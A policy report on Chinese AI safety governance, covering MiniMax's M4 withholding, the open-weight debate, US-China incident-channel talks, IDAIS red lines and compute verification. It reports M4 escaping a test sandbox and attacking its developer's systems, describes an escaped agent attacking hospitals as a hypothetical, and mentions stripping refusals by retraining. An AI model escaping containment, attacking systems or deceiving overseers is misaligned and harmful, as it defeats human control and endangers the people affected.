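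When MiniMax launched its M4 model in early December, it restricted some abilities in the public version and said it would offer them only to a small number of approved research institutions in China. Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, reports that during training and testing, MiniMax saw M4 break modern encryption schemes that nobody was known to have broken before and find many serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used kinds of software. M4 also combined flaws to escape from an isolated test environment and attack the company's own systems.

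This is the closest any leading Chinese company has come to withholding a model because it was dangerous, and MiniMax gave up some commercial advantage by doing it. But limiting the full version to Chinese institutions also keeps a valuable technology in China, so safety may not have been the only motive.

### The argument over open weights

Chinese companies began releasing open-weight models to catch up. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues) traces the practice to two shocks in late 2022, when the United States restricted exports of advanced chips and OpenAI launched ChatGPT. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) calls China's support for open weights a deliberate response to constraints, chiefly its shortage of computing power. Chinese chipmakers can also design their products around open models.

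The strategy has also brought China influence. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* points out that open release has put Chinese technology into workplaces around the world while American companies keep even their older models closed. People who build on these models may come to think better of China.

There are also good arguments for open weights that have nothing to do with China's interests. DeepSeek says open weights help academic research, let outsiders inspect how a model behaves and strengthen society's defences. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, a British think tank, told *MIT Technology Review* that the clearest argument is that they prevent a few companies from gaining too much power.

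The claim about defence has some support. Lawfare quotes a company that ran an open-weight model on its own computers while responding to a cyberattack. The company finished in hours work that would usually take days, and no sensitive data left its control. Lawfare opposes an American ban on foreign open-weight models partly for this reason.

The case against open release is that a company cannot undo it. A company that runs a closed model can screen requests for help with hacking or biological weapons and shut down the accounts of people who send them. A company that releases an open model can do neither once people have downloaded it. According to *Media Monitor*, researchers have also found it surprisingly easy to remove an open model's refusals by retraining it. Hall, in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, sees this as a problem for the United States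 too, because American safety measures rely heavily on developers controlling access to their models.

This mattered less when Chinese models were far behind. In July 2026 Kimi K3 overtook Anthropic's Fable 5 on a popular coding leaderboard within a day of its release, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). Closed models are still the most capable overall, but the best open ones trail them by only a few months.

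Withholding a Chinese model can be very useful against cyberattacks even if, as supporters of open weights can argue, it would delay criminals by only a few months, until somebody else published its equal. Defenders with early access can find and repair flaws before attackers get the same tool, which is the best argument for releasing models in stages. The delay would help much less against biological weapons, because nobody can fix the human body's vulnerability to pathogens in a few months. A developer could therefore reasonably delay publishing a model that is excellent at finding software flaws, and refuse to publish one that is equally good at designing pathogens. DeepSeek's separate tiers for each risk would allow it to make that distinction.

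The Chinese government has not said that it will always allow the open release of AI models. Xi's speech in Shanghai in July encouraged "open source and openness" (开源开放), a phrase that *AI Under Heaven—01* traces to China's 2017 AI plan. The phrase covers sharing any technology that helps Chinese AI, including chip designs, so Xi did not promise that the best models would stay open. Tech Policy Press concludes that officials saw no unacceptable risk in publishing DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, but they could decide differently about a stronger model.

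In August, Cheung and Wang expected China to settle on a tiered system in which companies could publish basic models freely, frontier models would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay inside China. By late October the government had introduced new export controls on AI, but Concordia did not expect them to end open release. MiniMax's decision to reserve some of M4's abilities for Chinese institutions already resembles the strictest tier Cheung and Wang described.

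## Official talks between China and other governments

In 2026 China and the United States agreed to hold talks on AI and to warn each other about serious AI incidents. Neither has agreed to limit the AI its companies build. Their accounts of their meetings also differ so much that it is sometimes hard to tell what they agreed on.

### Geneva and Lima

China and the United States held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. A senior director from the White House's National Security Council and the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology led the American side. The foreign ministry's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs led the Chinese side. The Asia Society points out that China did not send the ministry's Department of Arms Control, although that department coordinates the ministry's work on AI.

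Accounts of the Geneva meeting differ on whether the United States sent technical experts. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, Chris McGuire writes that it sent leading experts to explain the greatest shared risks, while China sent diplomats who complained about American export controls on chips. The Asia Society thinks that technical expertise was badly lacking and that generalists staffed both delegations. McGuire led policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden, so he was in a good position to know, but he was also judging talks that his own side had prepared. Both accounts agree that China sent diplomats rather than people who test models.

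In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. *AI Safety in China* attributes this to the Geneva talks. In mid-2026 the Asia Society still called the Lima statement the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. The promise was easy to make because neither leader had any reason to hand that decision to a machine, and neither side can check how the other's command system works.

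The governments then held no formal discussion of AI risks for about two years. The Geneva channel and the State Department envoy's post ended with the change of administration in Washington.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Talks resumed because of the summits between Trump and Xi. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced that the two sides had held a "constructive exchange" on AI and agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue. The US government issued no matching statement. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, spoke of "AI protocols" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as terrorists and criminals. He expected talks to start within four to eight weeks, but they took four months to start.

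Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. Twelve days earlier, three American agencies had accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models through distillation, and China had called the accusation groundless. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that Bessent said after the meeting that the dialogue now existed. He added that the United States had proposed a system for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) is mostly about trade and covers AI in a single sentence at the end.

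Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September. According to Xinhua, Xi said the two countries could continue their AI dialogue, discuss risks and benefits, and work together to prevent misuse. The meeting ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*). On 26 September the two governments announced the incident channel and a round of AI talks in November, in separate statements. ABC News describes the Chinese statement as one page long and light on details.

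The statements agree on the channel and the November date but use different terms for the technology. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Chinese officials have mostly kept the old term. In its Chinese report on the next summit, Xinhua used "super intelligence" (超级智能) only for Trump's remarks, in a list of areas for cooperation that also included farm products and energy. Xi's remarks in the same report refer to artificial intelligence. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for much stronger systems, so one government could later argue that a written agreement using the term did not cover the models of 2026.

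The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing this as one of the trip's major achievements. The pledge would extend the Lima statement well beyond nuclear weapons. But Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) does not mention it. It reports Xi saying that the two countries should communicate and coordinate on AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. Xinhua's omission does not amount to a denial, but it is hard to hold China to a promise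 that only an American official has described.

Trump gave a third version. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that he told NBC they had agreed on the value of "at least minimum guardrails", without discussing what "minimum" meant. The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulation of AI.

| Summit in 2026 | Chinese account | American account |
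|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | A constructive exchange and a new intergovernmental dialogue | No parallel statement; Bessent speaks of protocols to keep powerful models from non-state actors |
| Washington, September | An incident channel, with talks on risks and benefits in November | The same, under the name "Super Intelligence Dialogue" |
| Shenzhen, November | Closer coordination on safety risks; AI under human control | Undefined "minimum guardrails"; humans involved in military decisions |

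It is unclear whether the November round took place. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, and he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen, but neither Xinhua's report nor Bessent's account of the summit mentions a separate round of talks. In a Caixin opinion article on 24 November, Gilad Abiri still described the round as scheduled for that month and wanted the governments to discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

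### What an incident channel does

An incident channel lets one government quickly tell another that an AI system has done something dangerous or may be about to. Its main purpose is to prevent misunderstandings. According to AI Safety in China, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University has warned that a country could mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack.

Suppose that a Chinese company's AI agent escapes from a test and begins breaking into American hospital networks. A working channel would carry the news in four steps:

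1. The company discovers the escape and tells a Chinese regulator.
2. The regulator passes the report to the official who staffs the channel.
3. That official tells an American counterpart which model escaped, when it happened and which systems it may reach, and says that nobody ordered the attack.
4. American officials warn the hospitals and have a reason to hold off any retaliation while they check the story.

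The two governments have not published rules for any of these steps. Bessent has said each side should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that officials have not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

People involved in the negotiations told Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a Chinese state-media account, that there had been too little time in September and that the specifics would have to wait until November. The account's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* argues that the governments should first agree on what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour amount to serious loss of control. They would then have to decide which incidents to report, how soon, what information to share and what to do if one side failed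 to report. Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, told Lim and Kok that the channel would need named contacts, a way of classifying incidents and emergency procedures.

Exchanging these warnings does not require either country to open its laboratories or data centres to inspectors, because neither has promised to refrain from anything. The sender reports on its own system, and the recipient can often check the warning against what it sees on its own networks. Sun similarly says that the channel requires the two sides to recognise shared vulnerabilities but not to trust each other first.

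The channel's weakness is that a government can choose not to report an incident, and it will be most tempted to stay silent when the incident is embarrassing or reveals a secret capability. If the two sides penalized failures to report, as Yuyuan Tantian seems to want, an accuser would need evidence that an incident had happened and that the other government knew about it. The channel would then need some of the checking that it does not require now.

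The first step may be the hardest. Companies will usually learn of an incident before governments do, but Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore notes that the plan so far leaves out the private sector. China's guide to AI emergencies would help little because it doesn't cover loss of control. Harjani also doubts that governments will use the channel well. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

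### Who negotiates for China

The foreign ministry led for China in Geneva, but the economic team under He Lifeng, who runs trade negotiations with the United States, has since taken a leading part. On 24 September, the commerce ministry announced a "first dialogue" on AI alongside the results of the eighth round of trade talks. Economic officials also have a leading part on the American side, because the AI dialogue grew out of trade talks that Trump had told Bessent to lead. The Treasury does not normally have a major role in AI policy, and the Asia Society expects Bessent's small staff to be stretched.

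According to the Asia Society, the foreign ministry can discuss principles, but it is short of technical expertise and lacks the rank and budget to direct the bodies that manage AI, which include the Cyberspace Administration of China, the industry ministry and the armed forces. The commerce ministry has more power, mainly through export controls, but the National Development and Reform Commission can overrule it in sensitive cases. Neither the foreign ministry nor the commerce ministry tests models, so if an American negotiator proposed a common test for whether a model can help design a pathogen, the Chinese negotiators would have to refer the proposal to people outside the talks.

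Putting trade officials in charge also makes it easier for each side to offer progress on one issue in exchange for concessions on an unrelated one, because the same people discuss tariffs, chips and AI safety.

Another encouraging sign is that Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, attended the leaders' talks in both Washington and Shenzhen. He may well have been there for other reasons, but he also has a post on the Party commission above the Cyberspace Administration, so the Asia Society expects the regulator's assessments of AI threats to reach the top leadership quickly. On the technical side, the Asia Society is watching whether China includes the scientist Zeng Yi in its delegation.

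The American government has a comparable problem. Its main testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has arrangements to test models from the leading American companies but cannot stop a release. According to the Asia Society, neither its staff nor other US officials have engaged seriously with Chinese safety researchers.

Some subjects would be easier to discuss than others, even with the right people present. The Asia Society thinks biological, radiological and nuclear misuse may be the most workable early topic, since neither Beijing nor Washington wants other groups to acquire such weapons. Cyberattacks are far more sensitive because each side suspects the other of using AI for them. Access to models is also a difficult subject. Chinese researchers argue, reasonably, that nobody can assess a system properly without access to it, but in Washington this can sound like a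 request for American technology.

### The United Nations, Shanghai and Paris

China has also taken part in multilateral talks. In 2023 it signed the Bletchley Declaration, as did the United States. The declaration recognised that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, but it set no limits and created no means of verifying what its signatories did. A vice minister of science and technology represented China at the Paris summit in 2025.

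Beijing prefers the United Nations and bodies it helped design. It launched a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 and an action plan in July 2025. It has also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. Xi promoted the organization at the Asia-Pacific summit in November 2025 and again in Shanghai in July 2026.

Chinese experts give two main reasons for this preference. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University says that global AI governance must not become a closed club of a few technological powers, and that China would not accept a passive role in risk assessments that the United States defined alone. Sun wants to take the Lima statement to Britain, France and Russia, and then to the United Nations. Yuyuan Tantian likewise wants the talks with Washington to include other countries' views.

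The argument about fairness is a good one, because an AI disaster would not stay in the country that caused it. The argument also gives China influence, since it lets China present itself as the defender of countries that have no frontier models. But those countries have little AI development to limit, and the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading Chinese foreign policy think tank, concedes that only China and the United States have the resources and convening power to create an effective framework. An organisation in Shanghai could set standards and share safety tools without the United States, but it could not slow a race between the two countries.

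China did not sign the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The Next Web reported that month that six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies had signed it. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no common risk limits. The United States did not sign either, so China's absence is weak evidence that it objects to such promises. China had also accepted a similar commitment with Washington on alerts six weeks earlier.

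### Pressure, parallel safety or a verified limit

McGuire argues that the United States should pressure China before trying to negotiate. In his view, Chinese leaders worry much more about falling further behind in AI than about terrorists with dangerous models, and they see safety talks as a way to get technology. He adds that China has a poor record on arms control and that Chinese military strategists regard arms control as a tool great powers use to protect their advantages. China also never experienced anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis, which gave American and Soviet leaders a personal fear of catastrophe.

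He would allow a dialogue, but only on safety, while Washington closed the loopholes in its chip controls. Writing before the May summit, he put the American lead at eight months and thought tighter controls could extend it to 18 to 24 months. He expected that China would then fear American AI enough to want limits on it, and would keep its promises for fear of being caught.

Events since May give McGuire some support. The United States tightened chip restrictions on 16 November and Xi still met Trump three days later, so pressure did not end the talks. The incident channel, the main result of the talks so far, places no limits on Chinese AI, as he would have predicted.

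But his plan depends on American AI being good enough to detect Chinese cheating, even though he says any agreement would be impossible to verify. He also doesn't explain why the United States would accept limits on itself once it was two years ahead. Pressure on China may also strengthen the suspicion it is meant to overcome. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American advisory firm, told Lim and Kok that China sees Washington's "zero sum" attitude as the main problem. Chinese state newspapers already describe American safety warnings as a plan to contain China.

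Matt Sheehan proposes a more modest approach that he calls "AI safety in parallel". Each government would make AI safer at home because its own security required it, whatever the other did, and the two would share what they learned. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) thinks the most useful thing to share would be tests for dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens or evading human control. Such knowledge can also help a rival build better models, so he suggests weighing the gain in safety against the gain in capability. A technique that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable would probably be worth giving even to an adversary.

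Sheehan does not expect American officials to believe what their Chinese counterparts tell them. He thinks a long technical conversation will usually show whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk. Without that contact, each government will assume that the other is ignoring safety and will feel more pressure to race. Like McGuire, he would refuse to trade chips for safety promises, and he would walk away if that trade was all China wanted. Xiao Qian's proposals are close to his. She considers a sweeping framework unrealistic and suggests exchanges on evaluation, joint or parallel exercises, and communication about incidents.

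Parallel safety is the approach closest to what the two governments are doing, but it works only if both act at home. Trump has rejected strong regulation, and China has no binding rule written to prevent loss of control. Sharing safety information would also do little to secure precautions that could put a country behind. A government may be willing to share a test for dangerous abilities but still refuse to delay a model while its rival keeps going. Sheehan says his approach might prove insufficient, and the countries would then have to adapt quickly.

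If racing is itself the danger, each side might be willing to stop only if the other stopped too, and neither would take the other's word for it. Any limit would therefore have to be verified, including the halt to superintelligence that MIRI wants. Verification would also address McGuire's complaint that China breaks its promises, because the limit would not depend on good faith.

McGuire replies that such checks are impossible, and Sheehan thinks that strong, binding agreements are probably not achievable for now. Neither government has asked for such an agreement. The Asia Society expects a process of at least one to two years that leads to technical exchanges and narrow confidence-building measures, rather than a single arms-control treaty.

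These objections count strongly against expecting a treaty soon, but much less against working out how to verify one. In McGuire's own history, American and Soviet negotiators reached no agreement on nuclear weapons until the Cuban Missile Crisis, and then signed a hotline agreement and a partial test ban within about nine months. They could move that fast partly because scientists had already spent years learning how to detect nuclear explosions from a distance.

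## Unofficial dialogues between Chinese and foreign experts

Chinese and foreign experts kept discussing AI risk during the two years when the Chinese and US governments held no formal talks on it. Concordia AI counts 12 unofficial dialogues between China and the West, according to ChinaTalk. The participants have agreed on much more than their governments have, including red lines that no AI system should cross. A few of their ideas have reappeared in Chinese documents, most of which are voluntary.

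### How a Track II dialogue works

Track II dialogues bring together academics, former officials and other private experts to explore subjects that governments cannot or will not discuss in public, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency. Typically, an institution in each country chooses its own team and a foundation pays. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy run one of the oldest dialogues on AI. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation fund it, and the teams meet in neutral countries, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024).

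Many dialogues keep their discussions confidential. In July 2025 Concordia AI, Tsinghua, the Carnegie Endowment and others held a workshop in Shanghai on early warning and crisis coordination under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Xiao adds that experts need to be able to disagree openly without fearing that attendance will make later travel harder or cause trouble for their employers.

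Sharing information in these dialogues also carries risks. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) warns that participants could spread knowledge of how to build more dangerous systems, or accidentally reveal what their own country's systems can do.

Officials learn the results through briefings and from participants who advise their governments. In April 2024 Ryan Hass of Brookings wrote that he and Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, had summarized areas of consensus from the Tsinghua dialogue to help the two governments plan their first AI talks. On the Chinese side, Xue Lan can raise ideas from a dialogue directly with the national expert committee he chairs.

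The Chinese participants need at least tacit official approval. Most of them work at state universities or state-backed laboratories, and they could hardly keep attending if the Party committees there objected. Sometimes the approval is open, as when the government of Shanghai's Xuhui district co-founded the West Bund Dialogue, a network for AI safety discussions launched in the city in July 2024. This need for approval makes the participants less independent, but it also makes their signatures more informative, since a scientist at a state laboratory is unlikely to sign something the authorities find unacceptable.

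### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The best-known series is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, started it in 2023. The American research group FAR.AI organised the first meeting, and the Safe AI Forum runs the series. The forum began as a FAR.AI project and is now independent, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists the signatories of the first four statements.

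In October 2023, the scientists met at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, and released their statement the day before the Bletchley summit. Four signatories worked at mainland Chinese institutions: Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi and Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. In the statement, IDAIS (2023) asked governments to register models above a certain capability level, including open-source copies, and asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

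**Beijing, 10–11 March 2024.** The number of mainland signatories rose to 13. Among the new ones were Fu Ying, Xue Lan, Huang Tiejun, the alignment researcher Yang Yaodong, Zhipu's chief executive Zhang Peng, and ByteDance's head of research, Li Hang. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out five things that no AI system should do:

- copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance"
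- take actions that unduly increase its own power
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines

The next day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads. The organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm".

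**Venice, 5–8 September 2024.** The 11 mainland signatories included Yao, Xue, Fu, Zeng, Tang Jie of Zhipu and two researchers from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. They wanted governments to prepare jointly for AI emergencies and developers of the most capable models to submit a safety case, meaning a quantitative argument that would persuade other scientists that a system is safe.

**Shanghai, 22–25 July 2025.** Fifteen people from mainland institutions signed a statement on AI systems that deceive people and escape human control. They included Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Fu, Xue, Brian Tse of Concordia, a co-founder of the AI company StepFun and two experts from CAICT. The signatories asked for mandatory safety evaluations and for research on systems that are safe by design. Concordia saw more urgency in this statement because it described behaviour that some systems already showed, while earlier statements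 had mostly placed the danger in the future.

**London, 17–19 April 2026.** Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin among the signatories at the Royal Society. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) contains the full text. The declaration is mainly about terrorists and criminals who use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The signatories wanted governments and developers to agree on levels of cyberattack ability that would trigger testing and a delayed release, under a "legal compact" and not just voluntary promises. In the English version, they ask states to commit to "prevention efforts"; the official Chinese translation adds that states should make these efforts together.

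| Statement | Red lines | Verification |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford | Immediate shutdown of any system that crosses one; the lines are not defined | Independent audits of developers; government monitoring of large data centres |
| Beijing | Five, listed above | International audits of each country's rules, with access to global markets at stake |
| Venice | Beijing's five, plus thresholds that give early warning | Research on ways for states to check developers' claims and, later, each other's |
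| Shanghai | "Global Verifiable Red Lines" for AI behaviour | An international body to coordinate standards and verification |
| London | None, though it proposes thresholds for cyberattack ability | No checks between states; leading AI countries should each be able to test models |

The Venice statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), is the most useful to anyone designing an AI treaty. It proposed international funds for research on verification methods that protect private information. Governments could first use these methods to check developers' test results and precautions. Later, states might use them to check each other's declarations of large training runs, through independent audits, software records and mechanisms built into AI chips. The statement also called for researchers from different countries to develop the methods together and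 try to break them, so that every side could trust the result. Eleven people from mainland institutions signed it, although China has reason to be wary of monitoring devices in chips that American companies design.

The London statement asks for much less, perhaps so that governments could act on it quickly, and Xiao considers misuse by non-state actors the most promising area for early official cooperation. But a government can carry out most of the London proposals without knowing what its rivals are doing, so the statement does little to prepare for a limit that binds them all. The organisers are still working on the subject. In November 2026 the Safe AI Forum published a paper by Chinese and foreign experts in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026).

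### Tsinghua, Brookings and other series

The Tsinghua–Brookings dialogue predates IDAIS and focuses on national security. The two institutions held 14 rounds between October 2019 and June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The talks continued through the pandemic and changes of administration in Washington.

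Over seven years of meetings, the two institutions have also produced three reports on AI terminology. These are useful because the two governments still cannot agree on a name for the technology they are negotiating about.

Sun Chenghao thinks Track II dialogues could do more on military AI. He suggests that experts break down nuclear weapon systems and conflict scenarios into steps, such as deployment and decision-making, and identify the risk that AI adds at each one. He thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, so China and the United States need to agree on which uses are unacceptable. Experts could also discuss extending the Lima principle of human control to other strategic weapons. Retired officers can do this work before serving officers are allowed to take part.

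Other series cover narrower subjects or include more countries. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment convenes dialogues between American and Chinese AI experts. In May 2024, around the time of the official talks in Geneva, Americans and Chinese with close government ties met in Thailand for what DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) called a "deeper-diving exchange".

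Biosecurity talks have produced a joint statement by the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA) and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit. The *CACDA-NTI Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity* makes seven requests, including one for mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders and the customers who place them. This request is more specific than most AI diplomacy, and DNA suppliers would know how to comply with it.

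Singapore offers a venue outside both countries. Its government brought scientists together in April 2025 to agree on research priorities, and Chinese researchers, including Huang Minlie of Tsinghua, have taken part. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the second edition of the resulting document, has sections on assessing loss-of-control risk and on secure facilities for testing models. Its "verification" section is about checking that an AI system works as specified, not that a country is keeping an agreement.

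### Do the talks change policy?

ITU says that statements such as those from Oxford and Beijing "have informed" later official negotiations, but gives no example. Its footnote cites the comparison of policy documents by Siddiqui and colleagues, which proposes topics for dialogues but does not study what past dialogues achieved. According to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, Zhang Ya-Qin has claimed that governments, including China's, used the IDAIS statements in making policy. He was in a position to hear about this, but he also helped found IDAIS.

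The closest match in wording is between the Venice statement and CnAISDA's founding document. The Venice signatories proposed "early-warning thresholds", levels of ability that indicate a model may be close to a red line. Five months later, the founding document called for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that could cause catastrophe. Yao, Xue, Zeng and Fu all signed the Venice statement and became leading figures in CnAISDA, so they probably brought the idea with them. The idea may have been partly Chinese originally, because Zhou Bowen had proposed yellow warning lines and red lines in Shanghai two months before Venice.

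The idea then spread to companies. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia built their 2025 risk framework around red lines and early warning indicators. It covers self-replication, deception, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks, all of which appear in the Beijing statement. Two of the laboratory's researchers had signed in Venice. In December 2026 DeepSeek borrowed categories from the framework's second version for its own red lines, which limit the models it may publish. Nobody has documented each step by which the idea spread, but the same people and terms appear at several points.

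One proposal in a state document may have come from these dialogues. In Beijing in March 2024, the scientists asked countries to register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or ability. Six months later, TC260 proposed registering AI systems above a threshold of computing and reasoning power. TC260 could equally have taken the idea from President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required American developers to report very large training runs.

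The evidence that the dialogues influenced agreements between governments is weaker. Hass and Kahl gave their advice one month before the Geneva talks and seven months before the Lima statement, but the timing does not show that negotiators used it. The incident channel of September 2026 resembles what experts discussed at the Shanghai workshop on crisis coordination, and the Venice signatories had also asked for incident reporting. But Scott Bessent said the United States had proposed the channel, and the AI breakouts that summer had given American officials a more obvious reason to want one.

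Confidentiality makes the influence of Track II dialogues harder to judge. An official who takes an idea from a private meeting has no reason to cite it, so the public record probably understates that influence. Confidentiality also lets organisers claim influence that nobody can disprove.

### The same people, with no power to commit anyone

Sceptics object that the same few people keep meeting and agreeing with each other, and the signatory lists partly support them. Twenty-five people from mainland institutions signed at least one of the first four IDAIS statements, and six of them signed three or more: Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng, Xue, Fu and Zhang Hongjiang. Yao, Zeng and Tse also signed a statement on AI and biology that NTI published. Agreement among people who already worry about catastrophe is weak evidence of opinion in the Chinese ministries or companies that do not attend.

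However, the group has grown, and eight of the 15 mainland signatories in Shanghai were new to the series. One of them, Wei Kai of CAICT, is a more useful recruit than another famous professor would be because he writes standards. He became a vice-chair of TC260's AI safety working group the following March.

None of the signatories can bind a government, and even company leaders have not clearly bound their own companies. Zhang Peng of Zhipu signed the Beijing red line against AI that improves itself without human approval. In 2026 Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training". That is compatible with the red line if people approve the process, but the statement gives nobody the right to check whether they do. The statements that Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman signed in Venice and Shanghai likewise give nobody the right to check Anthropic.

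Xiao herself writes that the main obstacles to cooperation are "less technical than political". If so, another expert meeting will not remove them. Brookings argues for continuing anyway, because experts can explore a problem before governments have fixed positions on it. This argument is strongest for subjects officials have barely begun to consider, such as verification, and weakest for disputes like chip controls, where both governments already know what they want.

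The dialogues have produced far more text than practical work. According to ITU, some have used simulations and tabletop exercises, in which participants act out a crisis. The terminology reports, the Singapore research agenda and the joint verification paper also go beyond declarations of concern. But none of the series has published a test of a frontier model that Chinese and American teams ran together. The scientists in Venice asked for joint attempts to break verification methods, and none of the series has reported any.

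## What checking an AI agreement would require

Suppose China and the United States agreed that nobody in either country could start a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as multiplications) without first notifying the other government. This rule would be much milder than the agreement Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose, in which a coalition led by the two countries would restrict the scale of AI training. It would still be hard to check. Inspectors could easily confirm that a company had carried out a run it announced, but they would also need to show that nobody had carried out a large run in secret.

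### The size of the run

If a chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and training uses 40 percent of that capacity, the calculation is:

10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days

A chip-day is one chip running for one day. A company could reach the threshold with about 29,000 chips in 100 days, or 58,000 in 50 days.

The result depends heavily on the 40 percent figure. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research institute RAND, gives the range seen in practice as below 1 percent to around 90 percent. A team that reached 60 percent would need only about 19,000 chips for 100 days. Inspectors therefore have to assume that a cheater is efficient. This is hard on honest companies with less skilled engineers, whose chips will run longer than their declared work seems to need.

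### What a state would declare and inspectors would check

Each government would declare where its large groups of AI chips are, who owns them and what they have been used for. A full record of a training run is more sensitive than the chips' locations because it includes the model's weights, code and data, which are a company's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues therefore want companies to submit these records only through technology that lets inspectors test the contents without seeing them.

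Inspectors would then have four questions to answer:

- Did the company do the work it declared?
- Did that work comply with the rule?
- Did the declared chips do anything else?
- Are there large groups of chips that nobody declared?

A cheat will go for whichever question the inspectors are worst at answering.

A declared site with 50,000 chips, for example, has 5 million chip-days available in 100 days. Inspectors count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. The company says it used the site for a small training run and a chatbot. To check the training run, the inspectors pick two consecutive saved copies of the model at random, rerun the training between them and see whether the result is nearly the same. For the chatbot, they rerun a random sample of its answers. If they can account for 4.5 million chip-days this way, the remaining 500,000 are only about a sixth of what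 a secret run would need.

### How a cheat might respond

Six sites with the same gap could complete the run together. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that several groups of about 5,000 chips might jointly carry out a large run, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres and add up the unexplained chip-days across the country.

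A company could also split the run over time by stopping just below 10²⁶ operations and continuing a month later under a new name. The treaty could prevent this by counting all the computing that went into a model, including computing used for earlier versions.

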